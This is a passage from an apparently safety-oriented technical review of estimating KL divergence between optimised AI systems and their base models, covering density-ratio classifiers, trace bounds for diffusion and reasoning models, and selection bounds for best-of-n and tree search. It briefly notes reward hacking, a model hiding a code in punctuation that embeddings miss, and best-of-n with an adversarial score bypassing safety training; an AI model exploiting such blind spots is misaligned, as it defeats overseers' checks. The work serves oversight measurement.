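Rhodes and colleagues also tested the method by modelling images of handwritten digits. They started from a normal distribution and estimated the density ratio between the images and that distribution. A single classifier barely improved the model's fit, while telescoping improved it by roughly 360 nats per image. When they started from a neural network that already fitted the images well, the two methods did almost equally well, so the intermediate distributions matter mainly when P and Q are far apart.

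### The 2023 objection and the multinomial method

In telescoping, each classifier learns from samples of two neighbouring distributions, but the KL estimate evaluates all the classifiers on samples from P. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch and found that it did no harm in their experiments. Srivastava, Han and colleagues found that it can cause large errors in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023). They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1. Each classifier was accurate on the samples it had trained on, but the classifiers and their combined estimate were inaccurate on samples from P and Q.

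Their alternative trains a single classifier on all the distributions at once, with one class for P, one for Q and one for each auxiliary distribution. The classifier produces a score h for each class. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, the difference h_P(x) − h_Q(x) equals ln(P(x)/Q(x)) wherever any of the distributions has samples. The auxiliary distributions no longer have to form a chain, and one broad distribution that overlaps both P and Q can be enough.

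| Test problem | True KL, nats | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 dimensions | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| 40 dimensions, shifted means | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
| 320 dimensions | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
| 320 dimensions, shifted means | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

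The single classifier's results are the most worrying for safety. Its estimates were between 20 and 29 nats for every true divergence from 80 to 356 nats. In the one-dimensional problems, its estimate fell slightly as the distributions moved further apart. Someone who saw an estimate of 22 nats could not tell whether the system was 22 or 350 nats from its base.

The multinomial results need careful interpretation because, at 200 nats, no feasible sample from Q contains anything near P's outputs. The auxiliary samples in that region show that Q's density is tiny but don't determine its value. The classifier could still fit Q where Q has samples and extrapolate correctly to where P does, because its scores in these tests were quadratic functions of x, the correct form for normal distributions. Srivastava and colleagues report that cutting the sample from 100,000 to 1,000 did not change the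 one-dimensional results, as one would expect if the quadratic form supplied most of the information.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested cases where the quadratic form was wrong, including distributions with heavier tails than the normal. The estimates stayed within about 10 per cent of the true values, for example an estimate of 113.5 nats for a true value of 103.1. Nobody knows an equivalent formula for the log ratio between two language models. Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on the error and warn that an estimate may be too high or too low.

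### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends telescoping to a continuous path of distributions from P to Q. A neural network learns how fast the log density at each point changes along the path, and adding up these changes gives the log ratio. This can be slow because earlier methods evaluate the network many times for each output. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) tested a faster version with only two evaluations and reports a mean squared error of 0.72 at a true mutual information of 40 nats, a typical error of about 0.8 nats. An older continuous method, also with two evaluations, had a typical error of about 17 nats when the true mutual information was only 20 nats. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the addition with a partly analytic formula that needs one step.

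*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) instead compares P with an equal mixture of P and Q. This relative ratio r never exceeds 2, so it is much easier to learn. But recovering the original ratio, P/Q = r/(2 − r), brings back the difficulty when r is near 2. An r of 1.999 corresponds to a log ratio of 7.6 nats and 1.9999 to 9.9, so an error of less than a thousandth in r can change the log ratio by 2.3 nats. The paper also shows that an estimate of P/Q can fall far below the true value where Q is nearly zero, even for one-dimensional normal distributions. Common neural networks contribute to such errors because they extrapolate linearly beyond their training data.

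*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) offers two checks for this kind of failure. Its method learns a gradual transformation between random noise and data, and may struggle when P and Q barely overlap. An analyst can plot the estimated log ratios and look for extreme positive or negative values. The analyst can also run samples from one distribution backwards through the transformation learned for the other. If the two distributions overlap, the result should look like the original noise. As with the effective sample size, passing these checks is not enough to trust the estimate.

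Amalanshu and colleagues prove that averaging the log ratio over samples leaves some uncertainty even when the log ratio is known exactly. An interval that is valid whichever distribution the samples come from must, with high probability, be at least (KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P))/N wide. For the one-dimensional distributions 200 nats apart in the table, with 10,000 samples, this minimum width is only about 0.09 nats. They call the bound weak and say that practical intervals may be much wider.

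Their more useful contribution is a set of realistic tests with known answers. They trained generative models whose probabilities they could compute, but hid these probabilities from the estimators. Separate tests used numerical representations of encyclopaedia articles, images of digits, and movements of a simulated pendulum. They then changed several path-based methods so that training also included samples from the distribution over which the estimate averages. This reduced the average error in most tests, though some of the modified versions did badly. In the article and image tests, the largest typical divergence between the two compared distributions was 18 or 19 nats, so these tests provide little evidence about systems hundreds of nats from their base.

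All these methods need samples from both P and Q, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) points out. Drawing more outputs from P cannot replace missing samples from Q.

### Embedding text or images first

Distances between raw texts are not very informative, so analysts usually use a trained neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts are near each other. Amalanshu and colleagues did this with their encyclopaedia articles and kept 64 numbers per article. An embedding only summarises the text, so an accurate estimate from embeddings approximates a lower bound on the divergence between the texts.

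The difference can be large. For example, an embedding that records only the topic would miss a code that an optimised model hides in the punctuation of every answer. Embeddings with fewer dimensions reduce the bias of nearest-neighbour estimates but may discard more of the divergence.

An embedding that keeps all the information does not bring P and Q any closer. Srivastava and colleagues make this point about an earlier method that first passes the data through an invertible neural network, which leaves the density ratio unchanged. In their 200-nat example, this method estimated 14.9 nats. A good embedding can still help a classifier by making the relevant differences easier to find.

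Removing the prompt is also a form of data processing. Suppose P swaps the base's usual answers to questions A and B. If the analyst pools the answers without their questions, P and Q look identical, so the classifier should receive the prompt with the answer.

Repeated outputs cause a separate problem for nearest neighbours. If P often returns the same answer, two samples have the same embedding, so ε is zero and the estimate can become infinite. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings keeps the estimate finite, but the amount of noise then affects the result, as the bandwidth does in a kernel estimate.

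### Best-of-n samplers and planners

A best-of-n sampler is one of the easier cases. It can choose an output only if that output is among the n draws, so it can raise the output's probability by a factor of at most n. For n = 100, the log ratio is at most about 4.6 nats, well below the range where Rhodes and colleagues saw single classifiers fail. An ordinary classifier is therefore a reasonable choice, and the bound on the ratio also satisfies Zhao and Lai's condition for the variance of the nearest-neighbour estimate.

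If the analyst has the scoring function, the problem becomes one-dimensional. Best-of-n treats outputs with the same score alike, so the log ratio depends only on the score. The analyst can score the samples from P and Q and estimate the divergence between the two score distributions, which equals the divergence between P and Q. When scores vary continuously, the nearest-neighbour formula works well, since its bias shrinks fastest in one dimension. The comparison is valid only if the provider uses best-of-n with that score; otherwise, it may miss other changes to the outputs.

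Divergence is harder to estimate for a planner because it adds up over a sequence of actions. At 0.5 nats per step, a 100-step plan is 50 nats from the base, too far for a single classifier on whole plans. The log ratio is easier to estimate on short stretches of the sequence. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) combines these estimates into a log ratio for the whole sequence. If each step depends only on the previous one, the whole log ratio is the sum of the log ratios for all neighbouring pairs of steps, minus the log ratios for the single steps that two pairs share. Longer stretches allow each step to depend on more of the past.

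They used the method to classify videos after as few frames as possible, which requires a log ratio large enough for a decision but not an accurate total. Measuring a planner's divergence does require an accurate total, and an error of 0.1 nats per step in the same direction adds up to 10 nats over 100 steps. A planner may also choose an action because of a goal it set fifty steps earlier, and short stretches would miss that dependence. The pendulum test by Amalanshu and colleagues is closer to this use because it compares whole sequences of 20 steps, but 20 steps of a pendulum are far simpler than a long plan made by a language model.

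## Generators whose output probability cannot be computed

A developer who runs a generator can record each output's trace as well as the output itself. The divergence between the trace distributions is an upper bound on the divergence between the output distributions, and it is often easy to estimate even when the output probabilities are not.

### Many traces, one output

Diffusion models and language models with hidden reasoning share this difficulty with latent-variable models, which draw a hidden code from a simple distribution and then an output that depends on the code. In each case, the probability of an output x is a sum over every trace u that could have led to it:

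P(x) = Σ P(u, x), summed over all traces u.

A program can compute any one term of the sum by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, but there are far too many terms to add up. For images, the sum becomes an integral.

### The trace bound and its gap

The probability of a trace and its output together is P(u, x) = P(x) P(u|x). The second factor is the posterior, the probability that the trace was u given that the output was x. The same holds for Q, so

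log (P(u, x)/Q(u, x)) = log (P(x)/Q(x)) + log (P(u|x)/Q(u|x)).

Averaging both sides over runs of P gives

KL between traces = KL between outputs + average over x from P of KL(P(u|x)||Q(u|x)).

The last term is the average KL divergence between the two posteriors, so it is never negative. The divergence between traces is therefore an upper bound on the divergence between outputs, and the last term is the gap between them.

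Suppose a generator Q flips two hidden fair coins and reports only whether they match. If P is the same generator with the first coin fixed to heads, it still reports "match" half the time, so the divergence between outputs is zero. The divergence of P's traces from Q's is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the trace divergence overstates the output divergence by that full amount. The traces differ because, after a "match", Q's coins are equally likely to be two heads or two tails, while P's are always two heads.

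### Diffusion, one step at a time

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, apply the trace bound to diffusion models:

1. Both samplers draw their starting noise from the same normal distribution, which adds nothing to the divergence.
2. At each step, a sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution. Its network predicts the mean from the current image, and the noise schedule fixes the variance σ².
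3. If both samplers use the same σ², the KL between their two normal distributions is the squared distance between the means, divided by 2σ².
4. By the chain rule, the KL between traces is the expected sum of these terms along P's own paths.

If the means differ by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 50 steps, each step adds 0.01/2 nats and the bound is 0.25 nats. Here 0.1 is the length of the whole shift, not the shift in each coordinate. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into an image. Shifting each number by 0.1 standard deviations would add about 82 nats per step, or 4,096 in total. By the data-processing inequality, the decoder adds nothing to the bound.

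To estimate the bound, a developer runs P, evaluates both networks at each step and adds up the squared differences. This is the same Rao-Blackwellized estimate used for language models, with normal distributions in place of next-token distributions. The plain log ratio of the path has the same average, but its standard deviation for a single path would be 0.71 nats in the 50-step example.

A small average shift is weaker evidence than a small maximum shift. If only the KL is known, and it is 0.25 nats, a one-in-a-million harm could become as common as 2.7 per cent. If the shift never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations at any of 50 steps, from any starting point, the harm's probability can rise to at most about 26 in a million. The worst case is then equivalent to moving one normal distribution by √50 × 0.1, or 0.71 standard deviations. This brings the start of the one-in-a-million tail from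 4.75 to 4.05 standard deviations from the centre.

Sampled paths cannot establish such a maximum, because they can miss rare large shifts just as they can miss rare large log ratios. A developer can instead enforce the maximum by running both networks and reducing any shift above 0.1 standard deviations to 0.1. This guarantees the 0.25-nat bound. The max-divergence between traces is still infinite, because the ratio of two normal densities with different means has no upper limit.

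### Continuous time and different noise schedules

With ever smaller steps, diffusion becomes a continuous random process. In a short time h, the image drifts by b × h and picks up noise of variance σ²h, where b is the drift that the network determines. If P's drift differs from Q's by Δ, the KL for that step is (Δh)²/(2σ²h), or hΔ²/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives

KL between paths = ½ × expected value of ∫ |Δ|²/σ² dt, over paths of P.

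Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random processes, makes this limit exact. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula with the starting noise held fixed, so if a system also changes the starting noise, the divergence between the old and new noise distributions has to be added separately.

The formula fails when P and Q use different noise schedules. If ρ is the ratio of P's variance to Q's at some step, each coordinate adds ½(ρ − 1 − ln ρ) nats at that step, even when the means are identical. When P's variance is 1 per cent higher than Q's, this is only 0.000025 nats, but it adds up to 20 nats over 16,384 coordinates and 50 steps, and to 407 nats over 1,000 steps. As the steps shrink, the total grows without limit, because an observer could determine the noise level from the fluctuations along a whole path.

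Two models with different noise schedules can have an infinite divergence between their paths but zero divergence between their images. For any noise level, including zero, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give a drift that produces the same distribution at every time. Running both models with the same schedule avoids the infinite divergence, but the bound then covers only images made with that schedule. Developers often fine-tune with noise and deploy without it, and the two samplers produce exactly the same distribution only if the network is perfect and the steps are infinitely small.

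### What KL penalties have done for image models

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human ratings, with the summed step divergences as a penalty. The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from one collection and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from another. A separate measure of visual appeal barely changed. Without the penalty, a model trained on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit" could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. *FDPP* (2025) uses the same bound to keep a robot's fine-tuned action generator near the original.

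Maximising reward minus β times the output KL gives P(x) proportional to Q(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that penalising paths instead of outputs generally gives a different distribution, because the optimum has an extra factor that depends on the starting noise. They remove this factor with a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the final image is independent of the starting noise.

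Under that schedule, the KL between paths equals the KL between images at the optimum, because the two posteriors over traces are then identical. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimal process changes how likely each image is but not the distribution of paths to a given image. Before training reaches the optimum, the path KL is still an upper bound, but a looser one.

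Their practical method, RAM, matched an earlier method's highest reward in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps. It saves time by adding noise to finished images instead of simulating the noisy sampler, and it drops one term from the exact equation. Its penalty is the squared difference between the two networks' predictions on those noised images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the time weighting in such methods is heuristic, which weakens the link to KL. A developer therefore can't treat the training penalty as a bound on KL in nats.

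Passaro and colleagues also tested the effect of the penalty's weight by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text legibly and comparing models at the same reward. They measured drift by the Fréchet distance between the tuned model's images and the base's, which compares the averages and spreads of image features. Raising RAM's weight from 2 to 5 reduced drift from 219 to 137. At a weight of 6, the model no longer reached the target reward in all three training runs.

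They then added a reward for staying near the base's images, measuring closeness directly on samples. On a test of placing the right objects in a picture, this lowered the drift, measured by Fréchet distance, from 120 to between 111 and 114 at the highest reward. Diversity, a score for how much images of the same prompt differ, rose from 0.174 to between 0.193 and 0.225, still below the base's 0.302. With 64 images per prompt, the Fréchet distance is well above zero even between two batches from the same model, so the drift figures are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring distance. Neither the Fréchet distance nor the maximum mean discrepancy, which they also used as a reward, gives an upper bound on KL.

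Other experiments also show that the penalty weight does not set a limit on divergence. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) increased the weight a hundredfold and found no consistent improvement in the trade-off between reward and quality. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL term made its method more robust to reward hacking but worsened its performance. According to *GARDO* (2025), a penalty can slow learning because the base model is usually far from the best one.

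The choice of base also matters for image generators, which normally use guidance to exaggerate the difference between the network's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) measures its penalty from the guided base because the unguided one produces poor images. Safety budgets require an equally careful choice of base, because a model can be close to the guided base and still far from the unguided one.

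### Deterministic flows

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow-matching model. Its network predicts a velocity, and the sampler usually moves the starting noise along that velocity without adding more randomness. If P and Q have different velocities, the same starting noise generally leads to different images. Q then never produces P's pairs of noise and image, so the KL between traces is infinite. The step formula also gives infinity, because it divides a squared difference by a variance of zero.

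A developer can instead compute the probability density of an image from the change-of-variables formula. If the flow carries noise z to image x, then

log P(x) = log density of z − ∫ (expansion rate along the path) dt.

The expansion rate measures how fast the flow stretches a small volume around the current point. It is the sum of the diagonal entries of the velocity's matrix of derivatives, also called the trace, which is unrelated to a generation trace. In one dimension, a flow that doubles every length halves the density, so the integral of the expansion rate is ln 2.

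To estimate KL(P||Q), the developer runs P's flow from random noise to an image, computing log P(x) along the way, then runs Q's flow backwards from the same image to get log Q(x). The average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over many images is the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

The exact expansion rate needs one derivative calculation for each coordinate at every step. Hutchinson's estimator replaces these with a single calculation. It draws a vector ε of random +1s and −1s and computes ε·(Jε), where J is the matrix of derivatives. The diagonal entries always count in full, and the others cancel on average. Errors still enter in several ways:

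- The random vectors add noise, which grows with the off-diagonal entries of J. This noise averages out of the plain KL estimate, but not out of anything that exponentiates the log ratio. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat inflates the average importance weight by e^0.5, or about 65 per cent.
- The formula describes a continuous flow, but the sampler takes finite steps. If the flow should double every coordinate, 50 equal steps multiply it by only 1.990. The log density is then wrong by 0.005 nats per coordinate, or 78 nats over 16,384 coordinates. Much of this cancels if P and Q make similar errors, but nothing guarantees that it does.
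- Running Q backwards in finite steps does not exactly retrace its forward path, so the calculation ends at slightly the wrong noise.

More samples do not reduce the last two errors. Repeating the calculation with smaller steps can reveal them, but the result is still an estimate.

### Published bounds for flows

A small difference in velocity does not imply a small KL. Suppose Q leaves its starting noise, a single normally distributed number, unchanged. P starts from the same noise and moves each number x with velocity −0.001 × sin(5000x) for one unit of time. No output moves by more than 0.001, and half the squared velocity difference never exceeds 0.0000005. But P's outputs bunch up around evenly spaced points, so KL(P||Q) is about 3.6 nats.

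Bounds for flows therefore need more than the velocity difference. The bound in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) adds a term for the difference in expansion rates and another that depends on the whole path, so the paper treats the squared velocity difference only as an easily computed proxy. The bound in *FlowCPO* (2026) is the square root of the flow-matching training loss multiplied by the squared gap between the gradients of the two log densities, and that gap is unknown in practice. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) trains models to match expansion rates as well as velocities, and describes efficient control of KL as an open problem.

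Adding noise back to the flow makes Girsanov's theorem usable again. *Theoretical guarantees in KL for Diffusion Flow Matching* (2024) and *Diffusion Flow Matching* (2026) use it to prove KL bounds by comparing whole paths and then applying the data-processing inequality. They bound KL(data||model), which is the wrong direction for limiting an optimised system.

The KL divergence has a finite bound if both systems add normal noise of standard deviation τ to their finished outputs. For a given starting noise, their outputs are two normal distributions whose centres are a distance d apart. The KL divergence is at most the average of d²/(2τ²) over the starting noise. In the bunching example, d is at most 0.001, so τ = 0.01 reduces the divergence from 3.6 nats to at most 0.005 nats. The bound applies only to systems that actually add the noise.

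### Changing the starting noise

Some systems change only the noise fed into the network. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the image distributions is at most the KL between the two noise distributions. For an exact flow the two are equal, because different noise always produces a different image. Shifting the mean of each of 16,384 noise coordinates by 0.01 standard deviations gives a KL of 0.82 nats between the noise distributions.

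Drawing several noise vectors and keeping the one that gives the best image is selection among finished samples, so the number of draws caps the divergence. Adjusting the noise step by step to raise a score has no such cap. If every search ends at the same vector, the system always returns one image and the KL is infinite. Girsanov's formula with the starting noise held fixed would still give zero, because the network hasn't changed. If the search is deterministic and reversible, a developer can treat it as an extra part of the flow and apply the change-of-variables formula to it.

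### AIDE, for samplers with awkward traces

Some samplers have neither Gaussian steps to compare nor a flow to reverse. For example, a planner might generate hundreds of candidate plans, discard and copy some of them along the way, and return one. *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) introduces the auxiliary inference divergence estimator for such cases. It needs a "meta-inference" program for each sampler, which takes an output and samples a trace that could have produced it.

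If the program proposes trace u with probability R(u|x), the weight P(u, x)/R(u|x) averages to exactly P(x), provided that the program can propose every trace that leads to x. The part of AIDE that concerns KL(P||Q) works as follows:

1. Run P and record the output x and its trace.
2. Estimate P(x) by averaging the weights of the recorded trace and M − 1 guessed ones.
3. Estimate Q(x) by averaging the weights of M guessed traces for Q.
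4. Take the log of the ratio, and average it over many runs of P.

The full method repeats this with the roles swapped and adds the two results, which gives an upper bound on KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P).

Both estimation errors raise the KL estimate on average. The log of a noisy but unbiased estimate is too low on average, so the method understates log Q(x). Including the recorded trace makes the reciprocal of the estimate of P(x) unbiased, so the method overstates log P(x). A larger M never increases the expected excess. For M = 1, the excess is the average KL from P's posterior over traces to the guess distribution used for P, plus the average KL from the guess distribution used for Q to Q's posterior. The trace bound is the special case in which P's recorded trace also serves as the guess for Q.

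AIDE's estimate is an upper bound only in expectation, so a single run can fall below the true divergence. A high-confidence bound still requires an assumption about how large the log ratios can be.

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka tested AIDE on approximate samplers used in statistics. On a regression problem with a known answer, AIDE overestimated the divergence by an acceptable amount for samplers that evolve a population of candidates, but by too much for samplers that repeatedly revise one candidate, because the guessed traces were poor. In another test, a common check suggested that a sampler was nearly accurate, but AIDE detected that it had missed one of the target distribution's two peaks.

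They also discuss how a user can know that the reference sampler is accurate, since in statistics it substitutes for an exact answer that nobody can compute. This problem does not arise when the reference is a declared base distribution, because the base sampler defines Q. The quality of the guessed traces remains the main obstacle.

### Hidden reasoning as a trace

For a language model that reasons before it answers, the trace is the hidden reasoning text. The chain rule splits the trace bound into the KL between the two models' reasoning and the expected KL between their answers after the same reasoning. Anyone with access to both models' next-token distributions can estimate the bound.

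The trace bound can be very loose. Suppose the base solves a problem by algebra 99 per cent of the time and by trial and error 1 per cent of the time, while the optimised model does the reverse. Both give the right answer with probability 0.9, whichever method they use. The divergence between answers is zero, but the trace bound is 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.5 nats. A divergence limit of that size would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to about 37 per cent. If the optimised model also words its reasoning differently, adding 0.1 nats per token, a thousand tokens raise the bound to about 104 nats.

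AIDE's recipe can do much better if each model guesses traces by writing new reasoning for the same prompt. The weight then reduces to the probability of the answer given that reasoning. In the example, the right answer has probability 0.9 given any reasoning under both models, so one guess per model gives an estimate of exactly zero.

The recipe gives a loose estimate when an answer depends on rare reasoning. Suppose the base uses some argument once in a million attempts, almost always gives a certain answer when it does, and otherwise gives that answer with probability e^(−30). A thousand guesses at the reasoning will almost always miss the argument. The estimate of log Q(x) is then about −30 instead of −13.8, which overstates the log ratio by about 16 nats. This error is at least on the safe side, because it makes the output look further from the base than it is.

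Leaving P's recorded reasoning out of the average in step 2 causes an error in the other direction. If the optimised model reached a harmful answer through unusual reasoning, fresh samples would probably miss that reasoning too. The estimate of P(x) would then be too low, making the system look closer to its base than it is. The provider therefore has to keep the original reasoning for each answer it uses in the estimate. A customer who sees only the answers can't compute either bound.

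## Bounds from the way outputs are selected

Some systems leave the base model unchanged and only choose among its outputs. The number of draws then bounds the divergence, so there is no need to compute output probabilities or collect samples from P.

### Counting the draws

Suppose a system draws n outputs from Q and returns one of them. It can return x only if at least one of the draws is x, and each draw is x with probability Q(x). Therefore

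P(x) ≤ Pr(at least one draw is x) ≤ n × Q(x).

No output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base. The max-divergence is therefore at most ln n, and so is the KL divergence, which never exceeds the max-divergence. The limit is 2.77 nats for n = 16 and 4.61 nats for n = 100. The papers discussed below give this limit for particular selection rules. The derivation here covers any rule.

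The proof assumes nothing about the selection rule, so the rule can be a trained scorer, a person's taste, a vote, or a deliberate search for the worst candidate. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one on its own follows Q. For example, if Q picks evenly among 52 playing cards and the system deals the whole pack, it can always return the ace of spades. That card is then 52 times as likely as under Q, and the KL divergence from Q is exactly ln 52.

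### The sharper bound for best-of-n

If the draws are independent, the limit on KL is lower. Many papers had treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n from its base. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is an upper bound, and that the true value can be much smaller. The bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.62 nats for n = 100. It follows from a picture that they use to derive the output probabilities:

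1. Arrange all outputs along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and give each a stretch as long as its probability under Q. Drawing from Q is then the same as picking a random point and returning the output whose stretch contains it.
2. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the output at the largest.
3. The largest of n random points has density n × u^(n−1) at position u, and the average of ln u at that point is −1/n. Its KL divergence from a single random point is therefore ln n − (n−1)/n.
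4. The output is a summary of the point, so by the data-processing inequality its divergence cannot be larger.

Beirami and colleagues finish the proof by comparing the two distributions interval by interval instead of citing the inequality. They assume that the set of possible outputs is finite and that no two have the same score. Later work by Youssef Mroueh, which they cite, extends the bound to continuous outputs such as images.

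An argument derived here extends the KL bound of ln n − (n−1)/n to any rule that chooses among n independent draws, whether or not the rule uses scores and whether or not scores tie. At least one draw lands in a set A with probability 1 − (1 − Q(A))^n, so no rule can return an output from A more often than that. Best-of-n reaches this limit for every set made up of the top-scoring outputs, so no other rule can concentrate the probability more. Since KL increases with concentration, no other rule can exceed the bound.

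If the base distribution produces a harm once in a million draws, the ratio bound limits best-of-100 to producing it at most once in 10,000 draws, while a KL limit of 3.62 nats alone would allow a rate of about 31 per cent. A provider that reports a KL figure for best-of-n should therefore also report n.

Neither number ensures that a harm is rare if the base produces it fairly often. If the base misbehaves once in a thousand draws, a scorer that favours misbehaviour selects it in about 10 per cent of best-of-100 runs and 63 per cent of best-of-1,000 runs. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial score can be an effective way to bypass a model's safety training.

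### When the base repeats itself

The bound ln n − (n−1)/n is nearly exact when the base rarely gives the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two base draws match. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the excess for n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long, varied answers easily meet this condition.

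The bound can be far above the actual KL when answers are short or predictable. In the paper's simplest example, the base returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1. Even if the system always returned 1, the KL would be only ln 2, but the bound grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The table gives the exact KL for this case and for two others modelled on the paper's tests, calculated from the best-of-n probabilities.

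| Base distribution | n | Exact KL, nats | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equally likely outputs | 100 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Two equally likely outputs | 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| Five outputs, the best with probability 1/10,000 | 100 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| The same five outputs | 10,000 | 5.67 | 8.21 |

With the five outputs, the KL levels off near ln 4 because the system soon finds the best of the four common outputs every time. It rises again once n is large enough for the system to find the rare one. A developer who measured a stable KL of 1.4 nats up to n = 100 and extrapolated would be wrong by more than 4 nats at n = 10,000, while the bound holds at every n.

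They also tested Gemma 2, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters, on four hand-picked prompts, scoring answers first by their probability under the model and then by their brevity. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at around n = 20. They compared it with a tighter upper bound that depends on the base probability of the highest-scoring output, which they estimated from 100 samples. If those samples missed a better and rarer output, the tighter figure would be too low, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

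Computing Q(x) for the returned outputs can tighten the bound, and it doesn't require knowing the best output. The probability that at least one of n independent draws is x is 1 − (1 − Q(x))^n, so the ratio for x is at most that probability divided by Q(x). For example, an answer that the base gives half the time can at most double in probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that the log of this limit, averaged over best-of-n outputs, is an upper bound on the KL. They also propose a sharper estimator and conjecture that its average is an upper bound too. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

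### Top fractions and rejection sampling

The quantilizer's limit on the ratio, 1/q, assumes that the system samples from the exact top fraction q of the base's outputs, which requires knowing the base's whole distribution of scores. To approximate the top 1 per cent, a system can instead draw 1,000 outputs, rank them, and return one of the top ten at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the probability of returning x is at most 1,000 × Q(x)/10. The ratio is therefore at most 100, the same as for the exact quantilizer. In general, if a rule selects each of its n draws with probability at most c, the ratio is at most n × c. This bound is also derived here.

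Rejection sampling draws from the base until an output's score reaches a threshold. If the base reaches the threshold with probability w, the result is the base restricted to acceptable outputs, so the KL and max-divergence are both ln(1/w). The average number of draws is 1/w. Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimator of this divergence that needs only the number of draws M in each run:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

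which is zero if the system accepts the first draw. A run that accepts its fourth draw contributes 1.83 nats, and the average over many runs approaches ln(1/w).

Because w is an ordinary probability, samples can give a high-confidence upper bound on this divergence, which they cannot do for an arbitrary system. Suppose 100 of 10,000 base draws reach the threshold. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, w is at least about 0.78 per cent, so the divergence is at most 4.85 nats. The rate can differ between prompts, so each prompt needs its own test. If the system stops after n attempts and returns its last draw, the ratio is also at most n, whatever w is.

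At a given KL from the base, best-of-n beats a fresh base output more often than rejection sampling does, but rejection sampling needs fewer draws. If the base rarely produces the same output twice, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats and wins 94 per cent of the time. A rejection sampler with the same KL wins 92 per cent of the time and needs about six draws on average instead of 16.

### Blocks and trees

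A system can also select while it writes. In blockwise best-of-n, it draws n continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues use the chain rule to prove that the costs add up:

KL(P||Q) ≤ expected number of blocks × (ln n − (n−1)/n).

For a 256-token answer with 32-token blocks and n = 16, the bound is 8 × 1.84 = 14.7 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for choosing among 16 complete answers. The bound does not depend on how the system scores unfinished text.

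Developers have a reason to accept this drawback, because Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with about a tenth of the draws needed when selecting among complete sequences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a simplified model in which the parts of a sequence are independent and its reward is the average of their rewards. In this model, selecting among complete sequences becomes less efficient as they get longer, because the draws rarely include a sequence that is good in every part.

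Tree search generalises this. Suppose a search draws b₁ first steps from the base, then b₂ continuations of each, and so on until the outputs are complete. Each complete output, taken alone, follows Q, because each step is drawn from the base given the steps before it. The tree contains b₁ × b₂ × … complete outputs, so the counting argument limits the ratio to that product, whatever rule chooses among them. Three levels with ten branches each give a ratio of at most 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This bound is also derived here.

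The product counts the whole tree, even if the search explores only part of it. The limit still holds because the result would be the same if the base had drawn the complete tree in advance and the search only decided where to look. Counting only the draws the search makes would give too low a limit. The 256-token system above draws 8 × 16 = 128 blocks, but its ratio can approach 16^8, or about 4.3 billion.

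The sharper blockwise formula applies only when the system chooses each block before drawing the next. Suppose a search draws two first steps and two continuations of each, and scores only the final step. If the final steps are independent of the first, the search is choosing the best of four draws, and its KL can reach 0.64 nats, whereas the blockwise formula would give 0.39. For a search that looks ahead, the logarithm of the product of the candidate counts is a valid bound, here ln 4 or 1.39 nats.

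### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and selects one at random, with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the candidate's score and β sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0, it returns an ordinary base output. As β grows, it approaches best-of-n.

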